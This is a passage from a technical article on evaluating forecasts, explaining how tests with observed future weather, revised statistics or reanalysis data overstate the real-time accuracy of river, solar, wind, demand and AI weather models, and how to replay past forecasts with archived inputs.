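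Without future rain as an input, the average KGE′ fell from 0.86 at one day to 0.41 at seven days and 0.30 at fifteen. Observed rain raised it by 0.09 to 0.48, depending on the lead time, while predicted rain raised it by only 0.01 to 0.06. A real-time forecaster therefore could not have achieved most of the improvement seen with observed rain. At one day, observed rain added as much as 0.55 in small catchments but made no significant difference in medium and large ones. At every longer lead time, the gain was also smaller in larger catchments.

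Li and Yuan's rain predictions came from a small neural network and were poor, with an average KGE′ of 0.27 at one day and 0.07 at fifteen days. A weather service's forecasts would probably have closed more of the gap. The "observed" daily flow was simulated by a physical model from recorded rain, because the gauge records didn't cover the whole period. Rain explains more of the flow in such a simulation than in a real river, so the study's estimate of the value of perfect rain is probably too high.

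### Nine months ahead with three months of weather

In mountains, snow stores water, so a forecast can cover a much longer period than the one over which the weather inputs matter. *A hybrid statistical-dynamical forecast of seasonal streamflow* (2025) covers forecasts made on 1 January of the total volume of water from January to September at the Mica dam, on the upper Columbia River in British Columbia. The researchers trained an LSTM on monthly temperature and precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis and tested it on each of 36 years in turn.

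They then gave the model observed weather for the first few months of the forecast and average weather for the rest. Real seasonal forecasts came from SEAS5, the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The table shows how well each version predicted differences between years.

| Weather supplied after 1 January | R² of the seasonal volume |
|---|---|
| Observed in all months | 0.74 |
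| Observed January–March, then average | 0.73 |
| Average in all months | 0.30 |
| Seasonal forecasts, uncorrected | −1.50 |
| Seasonal forecasts, corrected for average bias | 0.24 |

The forecast was as accurate with observed weather for January to March as with observed weather for all nine months. Observed weather for May to August alone brought no significant improvement, because most of the water that reaches the dam in summer fell as snow in winter. The experiment indicates that the gap would be almost zero by 1 April, compared with 0.44 on 1 January, for a forecaster who assumes average weather for the months ahead. On 1 April, the forecaster would already have the observed weather for January to March and could reach an R² of about 0.73 for the January–September volume.

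The January forecast was much less accurate with seasonal weather forecasts as input than with average weather. The seasonal forecasts were too cold and too dry, so the model built up and melted too little snow. The resulting volume forecasts correlated with the observed volumes about as well as those made with average weather (0.52 versus 0.55), so most of the added error came from bias. Shifting the seasonal forecasts to the correct average removed most of that error, but no version did significantly better than average weather. The shift used data from all years, including the year being forecast and later ones, so a real-time forecaster could have expected slightly less improvement. Precipitation forecasts were significantly related to observed precipitation only in the first month, but the dam needed forecasts for three months.

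### AIFL and the weather lead

The largest test of the weather lead comes from ECMWF. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) present a single LSTM that forecasts daily flow for rivers around the world, ten days at a time. Each forecast uses 180 days of weather, the last ten of which are the forecast period. The weather inputs are precipitation, temperature, pressure, and net solar and thermal radiation. The model also receives 203 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as slope and soil type. It doesn't use measured river flow, so it has to infer how wet the ground is and how much snow is lying from the weather record. Taccari and colleagues trained it on reanalysis and then fine-tuned it on one-day-ahead weather forecasts.

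On 2,003 river basins from January 2021 to September 2024, the median KGE′ was 0.66 and the median NSE was 0.53. For these headline scores, the model used one-day-ahead weather forecasts for all 180 days of input and all ten days of output. So to predict the flow on the tenth day, it received a rain forecast issued about nine days after the river forecast. The scores are a reasonable guide to the accuracy of one-day forecasts, but for later days the test is close to one with observed inputs, even though every input is an archived forecast.

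Taccari and colleagues then kept the model's weights fixed and replaced the one-day weather with forecasts for each lead time from two to ten days. The median KGE′ fell at every step, from 0.663 to 0.215, and the median NSE was negative beyond the fifth day. Nearly all of the loss in KGE′ came from weaker correlation, while the average flow and its variability stayed about right. The last column of the first table shows the same pattern. The weather forecasts still had storms of realistic size but on the wrong days, which gives a lower NSE than forecasting the average flow.

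These figures probably exaggerate the real loss. The description of the experiment implies, but doesn't quite state, that the longer lead applied to the whole 180-day window. If so, the ten-day test replaced last month's rain with forecasts made ten days ahead, and the model started from the wrong soil moisture and snow. A real forecaster knows last month's rain fairly well, and has a one-day-ahead forecast for tomorrow and a ten-day-ahead forecast only for the tenth day. Taccari and colleagues leave a test with the proper lead for each day to future work.

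The memory formula shows roughly how large the difference is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the R² with observed inputs is 0.80 and that rain forecasts capture 20% of the variance of rain at ten days and 50% on average over leads of one to ten days. For a river that depends equally on the last 30 days of rain, the ten-day forecast combines 20 known days with 10 forecast ones, so the real-time R² is 0.80 × (20 + 10 × 0.5)/30 = 0.67. If ten-day-old forecasts are used for all 30 days, the R² is 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16. In a catchment that depends on only the last two days, both tests use rain forecasts nine or ten days old and give nearly the same result. The exaggeration is therefore worst for slow rivers, and the basins in the AIFL test were mostly large.

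One flood in the paper shows how lead time affects real ten-day forecasts. In January 2024 Storm Henk flooded a small Belgian catchment of 182 square kilometres, and the river peaked on 3 January at about 57 cubic metres per second. AIFL's forecast from 27 December, seven days before the peak, missed the flood because that day's weather forecast predicted little rain at first and put the main rainfall too late. The six-day forecast predicted a peak of roughly 50, and the one-day forecast predicted 55.5. A test with observed rain could not have revealed the failure of 27 December, because the error came from the weather forecast.

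### Solar power, wind power and electricity demand

The output of solar panels and wind turbines depends almost entirely on the current weather, so predicting it for any future hour requires a weather forecast. Even so, the gap doesn't always grow as fast as it does for small rivers. Sangrody and colleagues compared the US weather service's forecasts up to six days ahead with observations at their solar site in New York State between May and October 2016. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

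| Input | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover (percentage points) | 26.5 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 35.6 |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| Dew point (degrees) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Temperature (degrees) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The cloud error was only about a third higher on day six than on day one, and the temperature error about a fifth higher. In an autoregression with φ = 0.8, the typical error would have risen by about 60% by day six. Most of the weather error was therefore present on day one, partly because cloud over one roof is hard to predict even a day ahead and partly because the forecasts had a steady bias. Sangrody and colleagues trained their solar models on observed weather, and all the models became less accurate at longer leads. The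 data cover one summer ten years ago, and weather forecasts have improved since.

Danner and de Meer (2026), in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, found a similar pattern with a newer weather model. They trained neural networks to convert satellite-observed sunlight and temperature into the output of two small solar systems in Colorado and Nevada, then replaced the observations with forecasts for the next 24 hours. The mean absolute error rose by 11% in Nevada and by 68% in Colorado. The sunlight forecasts were almost as accurate on the second day as on the first, and Danner and de Meer conclude that forecast errors don't always grow steadily with lead time.

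Bias helps explain both the large gap in Colorado and the slow growth. Temperature forecasts there were 3.9°C too high on average, out of a mean absolute error of 4.0°C, and the sunlight forecasts were also too high. A constant bias adds the same amount to σu² at every lead, so it produces a gap on the first day that doesn't grow. It is also the easiest part of the input error to remove. Input error depends on the time of day as well as the lead time. Sunlight forecasts have almost no error at night, so an analyst should compare noon on day one with noon on day two, not hour 12 with hour 24.

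*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026), another solar study, reports the gap at a single lead time. R² fell by a fifth, from 0.573 with reanalysis weather to 0.459 with weather forecast 24 hours ahead. Some of the drop may come from the change of weather product, which also reduced the number of weather variables from 15 to 12.

A newer weather forecast, with a slightly shorter lead time, doesn't always reduce the error. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) used a commercial archive of forecasts of British wind output, solar output and electricity demand, made from successive runs of weather models. Alfalah compared the runs that traders could have had at an auction deadline with the newer ones that a careless query of the archive would select. The effect of the newer runs on accuracy ranged from a 9% loss to a 24% gain, depending on the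 variable, the weather model, the auction and the season.

According to the error formula, the gap should grow faster for wind power than for electricity demand. Wind output changes steeply with wind speed, so β is large and a storm that arrives a few hours later than forecast causes a large error. Demand mostly follows the clock and the calendar, which the forecaster knows in advance, and depends only moderately on the weather. A test with observed inputs two days ahead is therefore likely to overstate accuracy more for wind than for national demand.

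The gap can almost disappear for a single building. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) used Google's pretrained model TimesFM 3.0 to forecast the hourly electricity use of a well-insulated university building in Delft. The model's accuracy differed only slightly between weather inputs from a nearby station, ERA5 and archived ECMWF forecasts.

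The Delft study tested forecasts only one day ahead, but another of its results suggests that the gap would stay small at longer leads. The model's overall error was almost the same without weather or calendar inputs, although its holiday forecasts were worse. When an input is forecast reasonably well, the gap levels off at the increase in error from leaving that input out. An analyst can measure this ceiling without archived forecasts by refitting the model without the weather and comparing the two errors. If the difference is small, as in Delft, the gap will stay small at every horizon unless the weather forecasts are badly biased.

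## Checking which inputs were known at issue time

When removing the future inputs makes a model much worse, unlike in Delft, the analyst needs to find out which of those inputs a real forecaster would have had. The check requires no modelling. The analyst lists every value the model receives, past values included, writes down when each first became available, and compares that time with the issue time. A value passes if

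availability time ≤ issue time

Most data files record only the time a value describes. A file of hourly temperatures, for example, gives the hour of each reading but not when a forecaster could first have seen it, so the analyst usually has to look up the publisher's release schedule.

*SLiDE* (Pütz, Glavas and colleagues, 2026), which presents a neural network for forecasting with outside inputs, uses notation that separates the time a forecast is issued from the time it applies to. In this notation, u(k,h) is the input value available at issue time k for h steps ahead. The value u(k,2) can differ from u(k+2), the value observed later, and from u(k+1,1), the updated forecast for the same moment issued one step later. If a data set gives only one date for each input value, you can't tell from the date which of the three it contains.

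### A demand forecast issued at 9 a.m.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in January, a British electricity supplier forecasts its customers' demand for each hour of Tuesday. British winter time is the same as UTC. The supplier uses weather forecasts from ECMWF's main model, which starts a new run every six hours. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) report in *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for global weather models, that these forecasts reach users 5.75 to 7 hours after the nominal start of the run. The supplier's own times in the table are invented.

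| Input | First available | Passes at 9 a.m. Monday? | Value to use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's weekday and holiday status | Years ahead | Yes | The calendar |
| Tuesday's peak price, which the supplier sets | Previous Friday | Yes | The price as announced on Friday |
| Tuesday's measured temperature | Wednesday | No | The forecast from Monday's 00:00 run |
| Tuesday's temperature from Monday's 06:00 run | 11:45–13:00 Monday | No | The forecast from Monday's 00:00 run |
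| Grid operator's forecast of Tuesday's demand | Noon Monday | No | Leave it out, or issue later |
| Demand up to 8 a.m. Monday, first meter readings | One hour after each reading | Yes | The first readings |
| The same demand after billing corrections | Four weeks later | No | The first readings |
| Sunday's temperature from ERA5 | About five days later | No | Station readings available by 9 a.m. |

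The supplier would call this a day-ahead forecast, with Tuesday's hours 15 to 39 hours after the issue time. The newest usable weather run started at midnight, so it predicts Tuesday's temperatures 24 to 48 hours ahead. A tester who takes temperatures from the first 24 hours of each run gives the model more recent weather forecasts than the supplier had.

Past demand needs the same care. Many demand models use the demand 24 hours earlier as an input. For 6 p.m. on Tuesday that is 6 p.m. on Monday, nine hours after the supplier issued the forecast. A past value is safe only if

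lag ≥ lead time + publication delay

For 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the lead time is 22 hours and the delay is one hour, so a 24-hour lag works. For 6 p.m., the lead time is 33 hours, so the model has to go back 48 hours to find a known value from the same time of day. A model that uses only past values of the variable it forecasts therefore gives the same result in both kinds of test only if the tester makes every lag at least as long as the lead time plus the delay.

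Even inputs that the forecaster sets can leak later information into a test, because the records show what the firm did, not what it had planned. A shop may add a promotion on Wednesday because sales were poor on Monday and Tuesday. If a test treats that promotion as known on the previous Friday, the model has information about the sales it is supposed to predict. The test should use the plan as it stood at issue time, but a forecaster outside the firm may have no such plan.

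Forecasts made by others can also be published too late to use. The grid operator's figure in the table is a real forecast, but it had not been published by 9 a.m., so the supplier could not have used it then. A tester who checks only that an input is a forecast would wrongly accept it.

### Figures that appear late or change afterwards

Some measurements take days or weeks to appear. In *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) used climate measurements to explain when their corrections to American weather forecasts for three to six weeks ahead helped most. They lagged every measurement so that it was available on the issue date. For the forecasts of weeks three and four, they used the position of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels around the globe, from 17 days before the forecast period began.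 The forecasts were issued two weeks before that period, which left a few days for the measurement to appear.

Economic statistics are harder to handle because they also change after publication. The table below uses invented figures to show quarterly growth in national output, in per cent, as a forecaster would have seen it on three dates.

| Quarter described | Published by May | Published by August | Published by today |
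|---|---|---|---|
| October–December | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| January–March | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| April–June | – | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Economists call each column a *vintage*. A forecaster in August had the figures 2.3, 0.8 and 1.5, which showed the economy slowing and then recovering. A tester who downloads the series today sees a contraction early in the year that the August data did not show.

Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly snapshots of the main American statistics going back to 1965, with each snapshot in its own column. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains the collection. In a real-time test, the analyst fits the model for each issue date using only that date's column. The target is also revised, so the analyst has to decide whether to score against the first published figure or the latest one, and should report the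 choice.

A revision affects the forecast in the same way as an input error. If the model has slope β on a figure that statisticians later revise, and the revisions are unrelated to the model's own error, using the first release instead of the revised figure adds β² times the mean squared revision to the MSE. With a slope of 0.5 and a typical revision of one percentage point, an RMSE of 1 point rises to 1.12.

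Revisions can distort a test more when the publisher changes the definition of a statistic. The US Commerce Department used to publish a composite index of leading indicators, which combined series such as building permits and share prices to give early warning of recessions. It sometimes replaced components that had performed badly and recalculated the index for earlier years. The revised index therefore appeared to predict recessions that had guided the choice of its components. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, reconstructed the index as it stood at each date and used it to forecast industrial production. The forecasts were substantially less accurate than those made with the revised index. The formula for revisions would have underestimated this loss, because it assumes that revisions are unrelated to the model's error, and the department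 had revised the index partly to remove past errors.

### Reanalysis and AI weather models

ERA5 fails the check because it appears about five days late, as in the demand table, and because its values for a given hour draw on observations made after that hour. Rasp and colleagues explain that ERA5 combines its weather model with observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC and from 09:00 to 21:00. The ERA5 state for midnight therefore reflects observations made up to nine hours later, while the state for 06:00 reflects observations made up to three hours later. ECMWF's *operational analysis*, the estimate of current weather from which it starts its live forecasts, uses observations made up to three hours after each start time.

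This matters most for AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast. These models learn from decades of ERA5 data to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they repeat that step until they reach ten days or more. Researchers often start their test forecasts from ERA5 too, which no forecaster would have had at the time. A hydrologist could easily introduce this problem by running such a model on past dates to replace missing rain forecasts. The results would look like reforecasts, but some would use nine hours of future observations.

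The training years of an AI model need checking too, because a model trained on data from 2015 shouldn't produce the test inputs for a flood in 2015. *GraphCast* (2022) uses four versions of its model, each trained only on years before its test period.

*GraphCast* also accounts for the look-ahead by scoring only forecasts that started at 06:00 or 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 and the operational analysis both look three hours ahead. It compared them with the observed weather at 12-hour steps so that the targets matched too. When the model started at 00:00 and 12:00 instead, its errors were visibly smaller, even at long lead times. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a later DeepMind ensemble model, found the same consistent advantage.

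WeatherBench 2 nevertheless uses starts at 00:00 and 12:00, because some of the physical forecasts it needs for comparison exist only for those times. Rasp and colleagues estimate that this changes GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%. The windows also cause a zigzag in the benchmark's six-hourly error curves. A forecast from midnight to 06:00 stays inside one ERA5 window, so the AI model only has to imitate the weather model behind ERA5. The next step, to noon, is harder to predict because it crosses into a new window, where new observations have shifted the state.

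*HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that estimates the current weather with AI, reports that differences in look-ahead can shift an error curve by 12 hours or more, and that weather errors roughly double each day. At that rate, a 5% difference in error corresponds to a shift of less than two hours. It would match a 12-hour shift only where errors grow by about 10% a day, as they may late in a forecast when growth has slowed. The 5% figure is safer because it comes from a direct comparison of start times. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) treats the effect as small, especially at long lead times, and uses all four start times in most of its analyses. It relies on the same GraphCast experiment that led DeepMind to drop two of them.

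Starting an AI model from the operational analysis removes the whole advantage, including the part that comes from the days of delay. Rasp and colleagues included versions of GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather started this way, and found scores very similar to those of the versions started from ERA5. Their benchmark scores each version against the analysis it started from, so the reference data also differ between versions. According to *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), the cleanest comparison is between models that start from the same analysis and are scored against it.

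Weather services now mostly test AI models from the starting data they would have in practice. NOAA (2025), the American weather agency, had forecasters in its spring severe-weather experiment judge forecasts made seven days ahead by five AI models, each started from American or European operational data. The Korea Meteorological Administration has run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet from three operational analyses since 2024, according to Shin, Choi and Park (2026), in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) scores DeepMind's operational forecasts against ERA5, which is fine because the truth in a test may come from later observations.

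Research papers still start forecasts from ERA5, which is sometimes harmless. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) does this to test whether half-precision arithmetic makes forecasts less accurate. Both versions of each model get the same starting state, so the look-ahead in ERA5 can't explain a difference between them, although the measured errors of both may still be lower than they would be in real time.

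The version of each input also matters. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) compared AI forecasts started from ECMWF's old and new operational analyses over two months in early 2026, shortly before an upgrade of the physical model. The upgrade made the physical forecasts more accurate. When started from the new analysis, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's own AI model got worse. These three models had received extra training on the older analyses. A test on 2025 data would have satisfied the availability rule and still overstated their accuracy after the upgrade.

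### Benchmark data sets

Researchers who compare general forecasting models usually take a ready-made data set whose compilers have already decided which inputs count as known. In the electricity demand benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues, the perfect-information setting for California supplies recorded solar output, recorded wind output and ERA5 temperatures for the day being forecast, none of which existed the day before. The table gives the average percentage error of the most accurate model, a version of Amazon's Chronos-2 that the team trained further on each data set.

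| Data set | Past inputs only | With perfect future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 3.23% | 1.67% |
| Anonymous North American utility | 2.69% | 1.99% |
| California | 2.55% | 2.13% |

The error halves in New England but falls by only a sixth in California. One likely reason is that the New England data include the grid operator's estimate of the next day's demand. That estimate is itself a forecast, so a model that receives it partly reproduces the operator's work, and the halving isn't purely an effect of knowing the weather perfectly. Kaljevic and colleagues label the setting clearly, but someone who later reuses the data set and quotes only the right-hand column may omit that label.

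The Favorita data set, from a Kaggle forecasting competition, contains the daily sales of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Pütz and colleagues describe its promotions and holidays as known in advance, which is reasonable for a retailer. The data also include the daily oil price, because Ecuador's economy depends on oil. According to Kaggle's description, the oil price file covers the test dates as well as the training dates, so competitors had the actual oil prices for the period they were forecasting. The advantage is probably small, because the test lasted about two weeks, over which the latest oil price is a fair forecast, and grocery sales are unlikely to respond to oil prices within days.

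The holiday file lists the April 2016 earthquake as an event alongside public holidays. This doesn't affect the competition, whose test dates are in August 2017, but a researcher who makes a new split of the data and marks all events as known in advance could let a model use the earthquake in forecasts issued before it happened.

The standard benchmark for electricity prices uses forecasts of quantities such as demand and wind generation as its future inputs, so a model tested on it has to cope with real forecast errors. It covers four European markets and one American market. Pütz and colleagues show a German example in which the wind forecast, not the wind itself, exceeds anything in the training data. The analyst should still check that each forecast came out before the deadline for bids, because a trader who had to bid at noon could not have used a wind forecast published that evening.

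### Judging a published test

A paper with an observed-input test often gives itself away in its data section. It names one source of weather data, such as a reanalysis or a station network, and mentions no forecast archive. It describes the weather as "known future covariates", a phrase that suits a calendar. Economic papers give the date on which the researchers downloaded the series, or no date at all. The word "operational" settles little, since some researchers use it for any model that could in principle run every day. A reader who is still unsure can put these questions to the paper or its authors:

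- Who issued each future input value, and at what time?
- Did the inputs for day five come from a forecast issued five days before, or from a fresher one?
- Is every lag at least as long as the lead time plus the publication delay?
- Which vintage of revised statistics did the model see, in fitting as well as in testing?
- Did any model that produced the inputs learn from the test period?
- If the paper reports both kinds of test, do they cover the same dates?

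The last question matters for *LSTM-boosted streamflow forecasts over the United States* (2022), in which Hunt and colleagues are unusually open about their inputs. They trained a separate LSTM on ERA5 for each of ten American river gauges and tested it on ERA5 from June 2019 to June 2020. From September 2020 they took part in a 13-month forecasting competition, downloading ECMWF's latest forecast each morning. They compared the LSTM with both the original and bias-corrected forecasts from GloFAS, the global flood forecasting system of the European Commission and ECMWF. The table shows how many of the ten gauges had a Kling–Gupta efficiency above 0.71, which they call highly skilful.

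| System | Test year, ERA5 inputs | Competition, real forecasts five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GloFAS | 2 | 1 |
| GloFAS, bias-corrected | 4 | 1 |
| LSTM | 6 | 5 |

The LSTM's live inputs were assembled correctly. For a forecast issued on 15 March for 19 March, the model received the start-of-run weather for 13, 14 and 15 March, then the 15 March forecasts for one to four days ahead. The AIFL experiment, by contrast, seems to have applied one lead time to the whole input window.

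The fall from six gauges to five still doesn't measure the real-time gap, because the two columns cover different years. At one gauge, the river was dry for most of the test year apart from a few short pulses, but during the competition it had a spell of low, steady flow, which is easier to predict. Uncorrected GloFAS scored better there with real forecasts than with ERA5. Hunt and colleagues attribute similar reversals at two other gauges to differences between the years, not to better inputs.

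The LSTM's test-year scores are also too high because Hunt and colleagues trained 100 versions per gauge and kept the five that scored best in the test year. They chose the network size the same way. A real-time forecaster could not have selected models by their accuracy on floods that had not happened yet. An analyst repeating the study would choose the versions on earlier years, then run them on the competition dates twice, once with ERA5 and once with the forecasts Hunt and colleagues downloaded.

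## Rerunning past forecasts with archived inputs

A replay reruns a model over past dates as if each one were today. Once the analyst knows when every input became available, the replay is mostly careful bookkeeping:

1. **Fix the issue times.** Use the hour at which the real forecast would go out, and include every date in the test period. A replay that covers only the days before known floods misses the false alarms.
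2. **Cut the data at the issue time.** Remove every value that became available later, including from the data used to fit the model.
3. **Fetch the newest input forecast that had arrived by then.** If that day's weather run is missing, use the previous one with its longer leads, as an operator would.
4. **Match each future day to its own lead.** Day one takes the one-day-ahead values and day seven takes the seven-day-ahead values, all from the same run.
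5. **Run the model.** Save the forecast for every lead, together with the inputs it used.
6. **Move to the next issue time** and repeat.
7. **Score each lead separately** once the loop has finished.

```
for t in issue_times:
    past  = values with available_at <= t
    model = latest version fitted only on data available by t
    run   = newest weather forecast with available_at <= t
    for h in 1..7:
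        future[h] = value in run for day t + h
    forecast = model(past, future)
    save t, h, forecast[h], future[h] for every h

for h in 1..7:
    score[h] = error of all saved forecasts with lead h
```

Refitting a large neural network at every issue time is rarely practical, but fitting it once, on years before the test period, also follows the rule. Running the same loop with observed values in `future` gives the matching observed-input test, and the difference in error between the two runs is the real-time gap.

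### One issue date, seven leads

*RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) describes its replay in enough detail to lay out a single forecast day by day. RiverFormer is a neural network that predicts daily river flow from 365 days of past weather, seven days of forecast weather and fixed attributes of the catchment, but not from past flow. The weather forecasts come from HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run, through *Caravan MultiMet* (Shalev and Kratzert, 2024), a public data set built for testing river models.

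Suppose the last day of past data is 10 March 2021. The model then receives these inputs:

| Day | Lead of the flow forecast | HRES run that supplies the weather | Lead within that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 to 9 March 2021 | None (history) | Each day's own 00:00 UTC run | 1 |
| 10 March 2021 | 0 | 10 March, 00:00 UTC | 1 |
| 11 March | 1 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 1 |
| 12 March | 2 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 2 |
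| 13 March | 3 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 3 |
| 14 March | 4 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 4 |
| 15 March | 5 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 5 |
| 16 March | 6 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 6 |
| 17 March | 7 | 11 March, 00:00 UTC | 7 |

The model uses short forecasts to represent past weather because a forecaster would have had them on the day, whereas a reanalysis arrives days late. All values for the seven future days come from one run.

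The lead labels are easy to misread. In MultiMet, lead 1 covers the first 24 hours after a run starts, so lead 1 of the 11 March run is the weather of 11 March. An analyst who takes it to mean 12 March will feed the model every storm a day late. Labels also differ between groups. Ozer and colleagues had to shift the dates before comparing their model with Google's published forecasts, because a Google forecast stamped 11 March counts 10 March as lead 0. An analyst can check the alignment by correlating lead-1 rain with observed rain after shifting one series by −1, 0 and +1 days. The correlation should be highest at zero.

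The hour at which a forecast becomes available also matters. The 11 March run nominally starts at midnight UTC but reaches users about six or seven hours later, so its real issue time is close to 07:00, when more than a quarter of "day one" has passed. River gauges often record by local day, while MultiMet's weather days follow UTC. In eastern Australia, ten hours ahead of UTC, the local 11 March starts at 14:00 UTC on 10 March, so 17 of its 24 hours are over when the forecast arrives. A one-day score there mostly measures how well the model estimates current conditions.

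Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that MultiMet records neither when each value arrived nor which version users received, so their test reproduces what was known by calendar date rather than by hour. For example, the historical satellite rain in MultiMet comes from version 07 of NASA's IMERG product, released in June 2024, but the test runs from October 2020 to May 2023, when forecasters would have had an older version. Neither problem is likely to change the seven-day scores much, because the large errors at that lead come from the weather forecast.

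Over 1,033 gauges from October 2020 to October 2021, RiverFormer had a median NSE of 0.594, compared with 0.537 for an LSTM trained on the same data and 0.555 for the first version of Google's model. The confidence intervals of RiverFormer and Google's model overlap. When the test continued to May 2023, on nearly the same gauges, RiverFormer's median rose to 0.643 and the LSTM's to 0.584, though neither model had changed. Ozer and colleagues attribute the rise to the different years. The rise is about as large as the difference between RiverFormer and the LSTM, which is another reason to compare replays only on the same dates.

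### Archived forecasts or reforecasts

Weather forecast archives mix output from different versions of a forecasting system, so a score averaged over eight years doesn't describe any one version. For example, the HRES archive spans several upgrades of ECMWF's weather model. Analysts should also report scores for each year, since the latest years are usually the best guide to next year's performance.

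One large public set of reforecasts accompanies version 12 of the US Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFSv12), which went into service in September 2020. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *GEFSv12 Reforecast Dataset for Supporting Subseasonal and Hydrometeorological Applications* that a reforecast should ideally match the real-time system in every respect, but NOAA scaled the reforecasts back because decades of runs took so much computing time.

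| | Real-time GEFSv12 | GEFSv12 reforecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 4 | 1, at 00:00 UTC |
| Ensemble members | 31 | 5 (11 on Wednesdays) |
| Length | 16 days (35 for the 00:00 run) | 16 days (35 on Wednesdays) |
| Dates | From September 2020 | 1989–2019, with 2000–2019 public |

NOAA warns in its guide to the data that the reforecasts are not an archive of the forecasts it issued. A flood agency in 2005 worked with an older, less accurate system, so replaying a 2005 flood with these reforecasts estimates how the 2020 system would have handled it. That estimate is useful for planning a new service but is a poor guide to how well the agency forecast at the time.

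The smaller ensemble makes the inputs look slightly worse than they would be in service. If the ensemble is well calibrated, so that the real weather behaves like one more member, the mean of n members has

MSE = σ²(1 + 1/n)

where σ² is the variance of the weather around the forecast distribution's own mean. With 5 members the MSE is 1.20σ², and with 31 it is 1.03σ². The RMSE of the five-member mean is thus about 8% higher. A replay that uses only one member avoids this difference but gives up the benefit of averaging.

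Reforecasts aren't uniform either. Those for 1989–1999 start from one reanalysis and those for 2000–2019 from another. Guan and colleagues report that a similar switch in an earlier American set changed the bias of the temperature forecasts, mostly at short leads. The 2000–2019 runs also start from the state at 03:00, so NOAA filled in the first three hours of rain from the reanalysis, using the same value for every member. Someone testing hourly flash-flood forecasts should leave those hours out, although the effect on a daily total is small.

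Archived forecasts are suited to judging a service's actual record, or a model about to run on the current weather forecasting system. Reforecasts work better for studying rare events, which requires more years of data than most archives hold. Where both exist for the same dates, running the replay with each shows how much the choice between them matters. The two don't overlap for GEFSv12 because its reforecasts end in 2019.

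### What Caravan MultiMet contains

Using ECMWF forecasts for thousands of catchments normally requires obtaining the global fields and averaging them over each catchment. Shalev and Kratzert did this for 22,492 gauges in 48 countries. They indexed each forecast value by catchment, start date and lead time, so a tester can pick the right lead time for each day.

| Forecast | Leads | Dates | Variables |
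|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF HRES | 1–10 days | 2016 to September 2024 | Rain, temperature, pressure, solar and thermal radiation |
| GraphCast | 1–10 days | 2016–2023 | Rain, temperature, wind |
| CHIRPS-GEFS | 1–16 days | 2000 to January 2024 | Rain, between 50° north and south |

The HRES dates in the table come from the data set's description of that product. The data set's summary of all products gives July 2012 to June 2024 instead, so users should check where the missing values begin. CHIRPS-GEFS, a bias-corrected and more detailed version of the GEFSv12 rain forecasts, lacks much of 2020 and every 29 February.

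The start date for all three products is nominal, because Shalev and Kratzert ignore the few hours between the start of a run and its delivery. They do not mark which values are reforecasts and which are live forecasts, so the long CHIRPS-GEFS series may switch from one to the other partway through. A tester should also find out which years of data the bias correction used.

The archived GraphCast forecasts need the most care. Shalev and Kratzert originally wrote that each year's forecasts came from a model trained only on earlier years. In November 2026 they corrected this, explaining that a single version produced the forecasts for 2016–2022 and that its training data ran to the end of 2021. The model had therefore already learned from the weather it was forecasting for 2016–2021, so only the 2022 and 2023 forecasts are fit for testing. A processing error also gave each catchment the weather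 from a quarter of a degree further east, about 28 kilometres at the equator and 18 at 50° latitude. Shalev and Kratzert advise against using this archive to judge what AI weather models can do, because newer ones have overtaken GraphCast.

### Observed weather first, then reforecasts

In *HydroDiffusion*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested their model in two phases, the way an agency calibrates a river model on past weather before running it on forecasts. The model turns random noise, in steps, into a possible sequence of flows for the day of issue and the next seven days. Repeating this 50 times gives an ensemble. The tests cover the same 531 American catchments that Saint-Fleur and colleagues used.

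In the first phase, Wang and colleagues trained the model on observed weather for 1980–1990 and tested it with observed weather for 1995–2005. In the second, they replaced the weather after the day of issue with GEFSv12 reforecasts for October 2000 to September 2005, without retraining the model. They used only the control run, the member whose starting state has no added noise. The table compares HydroDiffusion with an LSTM trained in the same way.

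| Score | Observed weather, day of issue | Reforecast weather, days 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median NSE | 0.75 (LSTM 0.73) | Relative to the LSTM only: better at day 1 |
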